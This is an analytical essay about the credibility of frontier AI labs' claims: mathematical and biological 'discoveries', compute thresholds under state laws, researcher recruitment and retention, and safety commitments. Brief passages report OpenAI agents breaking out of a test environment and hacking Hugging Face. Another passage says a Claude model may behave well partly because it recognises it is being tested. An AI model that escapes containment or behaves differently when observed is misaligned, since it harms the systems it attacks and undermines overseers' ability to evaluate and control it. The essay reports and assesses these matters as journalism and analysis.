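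The paper's suggested replacements are less convincing. Its glossary translates "reasoning" as "multi-step pattern completion over learned representations" and "superintelligence" as a speculative, non-existent trajectory. The first phrase may describe the mechanism fairly, but readers who took it as a guide to what models can do would have expected far too little of them. Replacing everyday language that exaggerates an ability with technical language can end up understating it. The glossary also omits "discovery", a word that caused two of the biggest disputes about AI in science.

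### What OpenAI "found"

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing hard problems. Another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, runs a website that lists 1,103 of them along with any published solutions. In October 2025, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

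OpenAI's announcement sounded as if GPT-5 had solved open math problems, as Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down* pointed out. The model had found published papers that solved them. Bloom, whose site listed the problems as "open", called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in Fortune's *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). The Decoder explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

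Sellke's wording was literally true, but Weil replaced "listed as open" with "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades, which was false. It was probably an honest mistake, because the person who ran the website was certain to notice it. The researchers admitted the error and mostly deleted their posts. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, joked about it. Both worked for competitors and had an incentive to spread the correction, which is one reason false claims of this kind don't last long. The error was unfortunate because GPT-5 had done something useful by finding solutions that a specialist had missed in decades of papers.

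AI was soon doing more than looking up old mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, took the 100 open problems that mathematicians' papers mention most and counted 32 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all, was proved in November with the help of AI.

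Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures also didn't support some sceptics' fallback claim that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving something true.

These results are also easier to trust than Weil's post because their form leaves less to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a question about the geometry behind optimisation problems. Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the disproof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's word that it is correct.

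### Who discovered the enzymes?

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, working for 21 hours, had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Most laboratories couldn't easily afford to repeat the search.

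Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

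The dispute makes one part of the claim more credible, because a system that a separate team had also found is probably real. The Copenhagen work casts doubt on whether Claude found the system first, and Mestre's suspicion on whether it did so largely alone. The second doubt matters more to most of Anthropic's audiences, because an investor or a drug company wants to know whether the next search will need an expert who already has a good idea of where to look.

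Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the instructions its staff gave the agents, including any they changed along the way. Its denial about training data addresses copying, which Mestre didn't allege, but not the question about guidance. "Discovery" was also a generous word because, as of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did. CRISPR itself became valuable only after people had worked out what it did.

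### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind described its progress in two different ways within about two months. In October 2026 it reported that AI had not significantly sped up its AI research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. An internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, although the new Gemini 4 Argon model rose above that trend. The lab attributed this to more computing and organisational investment.

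In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported this in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Part of the conflict may arise because "recursive self-improvement" is another phrase with two meanings. Anthropic's June essay used it to mean AI that needs no human help, while Kavukcuoglu used it to mean AI that helps people build the next model. Because 88% of code changes needed a person, DeepMind could say it had the second kind but not the first.

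The accounts can also both be true because help with code speeds up only part of the work. If engineering takes half of a project's time and AI makes it 1.6 times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.23 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimated that the same engineering speed-up makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on research ideas, data and computing for experiments. A gain of that size could be hard to see in a trend line and still feel major to the people running the lab. If each advance is harder than the last, AI might even be keeping the trend steady.

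Those explanations don't fully resolve the conflict. In October DeepMind gave specific reasons for Argon's unusually good score, and AI assistance wasn't among them. The October report covered a subject that alarms regulators and safety researchers, while the interview was about how quickly Google was releasing products. Each version suited its occasion, which is a reason to want better evidence, such as a comparison of similar projects with and without AI help, but doesn't show which version was wrong.

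A faster trend wouldn't have proved that AI was building itself either, because progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

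### Reasons to look weaker

Regulators can punish a company for exaggerating its AI to investors or customers, a practice called AI washing. A company can also gain from understating what its AI can do, since this may help it avoid rules that apply only to powerful models, calm a public worried about jobs, or keep rivals from learning what is possible. When officials cut off foreign users from Anthropic's newest models in June, the company's best defence was that the behaviour at issue was ordinary.

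In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that people often overestimated how much computing its models needed, 机器之心 reported.

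California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the main American laws on frontier AI, both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Kaplan's statement implies that many of the best models in the world fall below that threshold, but their developers can still be covered. SB 53 applies to a developer once it has trained any model above the threshold, so a single large model would keep Anthropic within its scope. Only some duties depend on the particular model. For example, the company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, but not when it releases a Claude model below the threshold.

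Commenting on backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement about "most" models was consistent with Mythos and Fable, the strongest ones, having used more. He thought Opus 5.5 probably had too. The European Union's threshold is 10^25, so a model between the two figures would be subject to the stricter European duties for general-purpose models but would not count as a frontier model in California.

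机器之心 reported that Anthropic had been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25, which would cover more of its own models as well as its rivals'. It therefore doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid the American rules. The statement could also please investors, since it implies that Anthropic gets more out of its computing than they thought. But they might then ask why it has committed to buying so much, and Kaplan was careful to call computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Experiments and synthetic data need it even when the final training run is modest.

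Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the fact matters to anyone who wants to control AI by counting computer chips. backslashN called it really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on this method, because a secret project would need less equipment than the agreements' designers had assumed.

Kaplan's essay was mainly about another measure a company could use to look weak. In November Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed that labs agree to limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. Kaplan objected that pretraining loss misses whatever the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. The losses below are OpenAI's figures, and the ability scores come from Anthropic's index.

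| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on how low a model's loss could go would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan also argued that a lab could easily make its loss look worse, for instance by changing how it ends the first stage of training. The lab would give up almost nothing by doing so, because customers don't choose a model for its low loss. To look weaker on a broad index of ability, the lab would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor might catch the lie.

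Kaplan has a stake in the question, because Anthropic's loss had been falling quickly and a limit could have held the company back. But METR, which is independent of both labs, also found a loose connection between loss and ability. OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but its models' ability had not improved correspondingly faster.

Thresholds also affect what the public hears about accidents. After OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

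### What outside testers can settle

An independent tester can run every model in the same way, use questions that no company has seen and publish embarrassing results. Such tests supported Anthropic's main claim about Mythos, which many people had dismissed as publicity. But they are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from 2024, raised the concern that the British government's testers had received only shallow access to the model of that name. Testers who can't turn off a model's safety filters may miss an ability that users find later, with more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind had let its outside testers turn the filters down.

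Tests can also be too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handled tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR's existing tasks couldn't measure much beyond that. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. Of four Claude models that Anthropic compared, Fable 5.2 had the best score for good behaviour but also showed the most awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

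Claims are hardest to check when they concern models that outsiders can't use at all. It is no longer safe to assume that labs will release their best models. Around the end of 2024, the newsletter Understanding AI argued that if OpenAI or Anthropic had a dramatically better large model, it would release it, even at a much higher price. That was reasonable then, because labs seemed to have little reason to wait. But Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's index, almost seven points above its best public model. Only Anthropic has published that score, and nobody outside the company can yet confirm it by using the model.

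Public benchmarks also cannot show how much AI is speeding up the labs' own research, as Anthropic acknowledged in its June essay. In September the company proposed that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their computing power and how well people oversee AI agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also promised to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Such evaluators could test unreleased models, examine the records behind a claim like the one about the enzymes and, if the company lets them, publish what they find.

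California's law also relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), concluded that the state still needed to build up its capacity for evaluation. Until it does, officials will have to accept many of the companies' figures without checking them.

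## What are researchers promised when they are recruited, and are the promises kept?

AI researchers can check a company's claims in ways that investors and officials can't, because they see its unreleased models and hear its internal arguments. They are also hard to replace, so labs promise them money, computing power, freedom to publish and a serious effort on safety. Within months of joining, they usually know how well the lab keeps these promises. Labs have mostly delivered the money but have a weaker record on the other promises, and the best-documented failures are OpenAI's.

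### Why a few people can ask for so much

Efrati wrote in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk's Feud With OpenAI* (2024) that everyone with expertise in building the largest models would barely fit on the bleachers of a high-school gym, and that they commanded millions of dollars a year. Most of them learned the work at a frontier lab, because very few universities can afford to train such a model. Labs therefore recruit heavily from one another.

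Very high pay for researchers can make financial sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with 1% less computing. That saves $100 million in the first year. The lab can't know who will have the idea, so it bids for people who have had good ones before.

Researchers want more than money. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in July 2025 that the researchers he was recruiting wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many AI chips as possible. Others want to publish their research or join a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously.

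Staff who act together can overrule a board. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and their threat brought Sam Altman back. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that the crisis had put in doubt, so it is hard to say whether they acted for Altman, the mission or the money.

### What OpenAI's founders told one another

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. The dispute made public many of the founders' early emails, in which they often discussed recruitment. Three days before the company's launch in December 2015, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote that top people produce the powerful ideas and that large computer clusters matter less.

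OpenAI's founders offered recruits a mission, but they didn't rely on it alone. When Sam Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new recruits, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the mission motivated them all, but that a raise would show the company meant to look after them. OpenAI did raise salaries, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman once told Elon Musk he worried Google Deepmind was trying* (2024).

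Altman had also seen that pay could distort researchers' judgement. In June 2015 he suggested giving them shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". That would have reduced the conflict between getting rich and being careful. Since 2019 OpenAI has instead given staff a stake in its own for-profit business, which ties their wealth to the technology they build.

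OpenAI also attracted researchers with openness, saying at its launch that it would strongly encourage them to publish. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind objected to the plan in an email to Musk, and the discussion turned to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves too fast for anyone to respond. Sutskever answered on 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch. He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help somebody unscrupulous who had more hardware, so OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He added in brackets that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup", according to the thread published by Internal Tech Emails.

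OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a public reply to Musk's lawsuit but ended the quotation just before the remark about recruitment. However, it also posted copies of the emails, and VentureBeat printed the whole sentence.

The remark shows that openness served OpenAI's interests, though not that the founders disliked openness, and Sutskever gave a safety reason for ending it. But a scientist who joined in early 2016 to publish would have wanted to know that the research director already expected to stop sharing the science. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that it would probably publish less in future. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 without revealing the model's size, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety.

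Google DeepMind has moved in the same direction. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month delay before publishing papers on generative AI that it considered strategically important. Researchers who want to be known for published work give up more by joining a lab now than they would have in 2016, which may be one reason labs have to pay more.

In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims for that reason (Fortune, 2026). The case therefore didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

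### A fifth of the computing power

By 2023 AI companies were using computing power to recruit researchers, who need it to test ideas about large models. On 5 July that year OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", and invited researchers to apply in the same announcement.

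The promise was smaller than it sounded because "secured to date" tied it to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the team had received a fifth of that and the company's total had then doubled every year, the team's share would have fallen to 5% after two years and 2.5% after three. OpenAI also gave no schedule, so at almost any point in the four years it could say the rest was still to come.

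*Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to 20%, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. The magazine relied on about half a dozen unnamed people, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman answered that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Sutskever left the same week, though he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members to other groups.

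Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so OpenAI had lost a leading safety researcher to a competitor that could advertise his arrival. Competition for talent might therefore make labs keep their promises, but only if researchers who leave can tell others why.

OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there, refused even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After *Vox* revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not enforce them. The next month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI,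 Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

### The pay offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta was behind in AI and tried to catch up by hiring. Altman said in June that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Still, *The New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old researcher accepted about $250 million over four years.

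OpenAI appealed to its staff's loyalty and also offered them more money. Altman told staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to them that the company was recalibrating pay. In August OpenAI gave special bonuses to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. *The Verge* reported that the largest were worth millions of dollars.

Anthropic refused to match individual offers. Dario Amodei said in a podcast interview that the company assigned everyone a pay level and wouldn't negotiate exceptions. He argued that someone shouldn't be paid ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick their name. He said many employees had turned Meta down and that Anthropic had lost far fewer people than other labs.

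Some independent data supports that. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that follows careers through public profiles, found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there two years later. The figure was 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But SignalFire published these figures in May 2025, just before the big offers, so they don't show how well each company kept its staff once the offers came. Anthropic was also younger and smaller than the others, and small companies that are doing well tend to keep their staff.

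Anthropic staff who believed in the company's technology had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one. The company was worth about 24 times as much when it went public in the autumn of 2026 as in March 2025. Even after allowing for the new shares it issued in between, an employee who turned down Meta's offer and kept their stock may have done better than one who accepted it, though Amodei couldn't promise that in 2025.

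Money didn't keep everyone at Meta, either. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that two researchers had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month in Meta's new lab.

### Staff who take the promise seriously

A company that recruits people by promising to be careful ends up employing people who care whether it keeps that promise. Jacob Coxon, for example, left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026.

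Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His complaint about Anthropic's safety work, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was that it couldn't withstand the pressure on it, not that it was fake.

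Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. Employees have to stay six months before they own any, and he left two months short of that (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). He did so with a huge share sale weeks away, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just criticised OpenAI too. Giving up the shares is much weaker evidence that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but that he was worried about what it would do later.

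Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science who publicly backed Coxon's warning, added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. These posts probably weren't planned as advertising, because underwriters wouldn't want them a few weeks before a share sale. Still, ABC News reported that the companies treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to draw attention to their own safety efforts. A lab may even become more attractive to other worried researchers if its staff can say such things and keep their jobs.

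Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, left in a similar way before Coxon did. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

Six weeks before he quit, Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, including one of Anthropic's recruiters. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 28 July, the letter had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026).

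Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relayed a rough estimate that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Anthropic's higher share is what one would expect if an appeal to safety attracts people who worry about safety. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed, and employees can more easily sign a letter when their chief executive has. The estimate also used staff numbers from LinkedIn and counted all employees, including salespeople. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. He had left OpenAI for Meta during the hiring contest of 2025, so a company that recruits with money can also end up employing people who worry about safety.

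The employers supported the letter, although it looks like pressure from their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, without asking any company to slow down now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of their test environments or machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that it was ambiguous on purpose, and defended this as necessary to get so many people to sign. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the July list were anonymous, so some people may have felt exposed even with their employer's support.

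Staff went further in private. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

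Two dozen people can describe a debate, but their accounts don't show how many of the two companies' thousands of employees agree with them, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than most. Neither company dismissed the report. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, a statement researchers can quote to management when they think a release is reckless.

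### Should someone who fears AI join a lab?

Hubinger and Marks share much of Coxon's fear and still work at Anthropic. One argument for working at a lab is that the strongest models and most of the computing power are there, so some research on controlling AI can't be done elsewhere. Another is that the lab will fill the job anyway, and a worried person may do it more carefully than the next candidate. A lab's own researchers can also raise objections before it decides whether to delay a model.

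When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help shape Claude's character, he thought there was a double-digit chance that the technology the company and others were building would destroy humanity's future.

Critics say that safety researchers speed up the race, because their work can also improve the product. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers concerned about safety, including Leike and Amodei, helped develop it in 2017. It later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use, and ChatGPT set off the race those researchers now worry about. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, replied in 2023 that others would soon have found the method anyway, and that holding it back would only have hidden how capable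 the models were and made the eventual jump in capability more sudden.

The argument that somebody else would take the job gets weaker the more a lab is willing to pay for a researcher. If the lab's second choice would be 90% as productive, a worried researcher who accepts the job adds only a tenth of one person's work to the race, and brings all of their extra caution. But labs pay tens of millions of dollars for some people because they think the second choice is much worse than that, so those people have less reason to say their work makes no difference to the lab's speed. Being hard to replace strengthens the case for joining only for people whose work mainly reduces risk, because the lab would struggle to get that work done without them.

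A lot depends on the job. After the resignations of 2024, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that many people in the safety community consult, limited the OpenAI jobs on its board to safety and security roles. Critics wanted it to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether, partly because a well-known safety researcher who works there also improves the company's reputation.

The argument has been used before. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This led to OpenAI, and some of its staff later decided they would be more careful than OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Both groups may have been right about their rivals, but they also added to the competition. Coxon told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at work about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

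Defenders of joining can argue that the race would continue without them, and that a lab full of worried people is more likely to stop in time. This argument depends on whether staff can change a decision when doing so costs the company money. At OpenAI in 2024, the Superalignment team couldn't get the computing power it had been promised. Anthropic's delay in training a model is a more encouraging example, though only the company has described it. Outsiders seldom hear about bad decisions that employees prevented, so staff may have more influence than outsiders can see. The models that employees described to Mills are a harder test of that influence, because both companies have a strong commercial reason to sell them.

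## How do companies win and lose credibility with AI safety researchers?

AI safety researchers outside the labs influence people who can help or hurt a company, though they can't stop a release themselves. Journalists ask them whether a warning is serious, governments hire them to test models, and worried engineers ask them where to work. The safety community has also supplied money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021.

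AI safety researchers ask for things a company might rather not give, such as access for outside testers and rules fixed in advance for holding a model back. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) offers some of this. It commits Anthropic to showing unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and to choosing outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. It also rules out contracts that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

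Admitting mistakes can also help a company's credibility. Anthropic (2026) lists several from its first year under the policy, including a round of tests finished three days late. The company itself judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders can only learn that a company missed a deadline if it has published that deadline.

### The race to the top

Safety researchers have long asked why anyone who fears AI would build it. Dario Amodei answers that a careful company at the frontier raises standards for everyone, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described this as making AI companies compete on safety.

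The argument's premise is that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does. Lansing quotes a passage from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude, in which the company calls its decision to build the technology anyway "a calculated bet".

It also assumes that competitors will copy good practices. Amodei says that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can adopt any safety technique Anthropic publishes.

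Finally, the higher standards have to reduce risk by more than the company increases it by speeding up the race. Nobody has measured either effect, so the figures here are invented. Suppose AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic didn't exist. If Anthropic's example cuts that risk to 8%, but competition from it leaves everyone less time to prepare and adds three percentage points, the risk ends up at 11% and the company has made things worse.

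Critics think the second effect is larger. In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning about recursively self-improving AI while it "races to build it first". Max Tegmark, who signed, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute, which Tegmark chairs, cited a METR report as evidence that Anthropic's work on self-improving AI had nearly doubled the pace of AI development.

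The signatories disagree about much else. Nate Soares wants the race to stop, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to speed AI up. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, an Anthropic competitor. The list shows that many kinds of people distrust Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of what safety researchers as a group think.

Amodei accepts part of the objection. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, because the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. He also says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

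The belief that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job is central to Amodei's case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this and hardly argues for it. If Amodei is right, better practices at every lab could remove most of the danger. But if making advanced AI safe is a research problem that nobody is close to solving, good practices would achieve much less, and lost time would do much more harm.

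### Did Anthropic say it would not advance the frontier?

Some critics believe Anthropic broke a promise by joining the race at all. The dispute became public in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 and advertised it as better than its competitors' models. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds AI safety work and had invested in Anthropic, had understood from Amodei that the company would not do this.

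| When | What Anthropic said, or reportedly said | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2022 | It wanted to avoid speeding up AI capabilities and worsening the race | An employee's remarks, and other people's memories of conversations |
| March 2023 | It generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress" | Its published essay *Core Views on AI Safety* |
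| April 2023 | The companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" | Investor documents that TechCrunch obtained |
| Before March 2024 | It had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch" | The impression Moskovitz took from Amodei |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 "sets new industry benchmarks" | Its launch announcement |
| After the launch | It had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art | A forum writer who asked the company |

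Anthropic did not promise in any of the published statements to stay behind the frontier. In its 2023 essay, it discussed which research it would publish and argued that safety researchers needed frontier models to study. It also said that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and had begun releasing it once the gap with other public models was smaller. This described one decision, though a reader could easily take it as a sign of how the company would behave in future.

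The private assurances are harder to judge because people who followed Anthropic closely remember them differently. One person who later joined the company had understood only that it would think carefully about releases. Another, who had been active in the safety community since before Anthropic existed, said they had never heard of the supposed promise until Claude 3 came out. Moskovitz's account is somewhat credible because he had invested in the company and had no obvious reason to embarrass it.

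The investor documents gave the opposite impression. In them, Anthropic described plans to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. The Future of Life Institute emphasises another phrase from the documents, a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", as early evidence that Anthropic was pursuing self-improving AI. TechCrunch connected the phrase with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. That is a much more modest kind of self-teaching than having a model design its successor.

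Most likely, Anthropic's leaders were reluctant to push the frontier in 2022, said so warmly in conversation, and later changed their minds without telling everyone who had relied on what they said. The word "meaningfully" would also have left them room to release Claude 3, which was only slightly better than GPT-4 on many tests, though Anthropic told the forum writer that it was noticeably ahead of the field. Whatever Amodei said, the company could have ended the confusion with a short public statement, and critics faulted it for staying silent. Under Farrell and Gibbons' model, listeners have reason to distrust private assurances of this kind.

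When one critic pressed Anthropic employees on the matter, they consistently said that remarks about not advancing capabilities were vague, but that the Responsible Scaling Policy was an explicit commitment. More than a dozen times, they compared the policy to the ropes that bound Odysseus to the mast as he sailed past the Sirens.

### How the companies rewrote their safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of the policy, a set of conditional promises, in September 2023. If a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have stronger safeguards before going further. The original text, which PC Gamer quoted, required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

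OpenAI followed with a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with another in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success for the race to the top, and says the same ideas helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice. Anthropic's example probably did help, but its rivals had other reasons to act. METR had developed the idea of such policies, and the British government had asked the labs to publish theirs before a summit in November 2023.

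Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

| Change | Before | After | Company's reason | Criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
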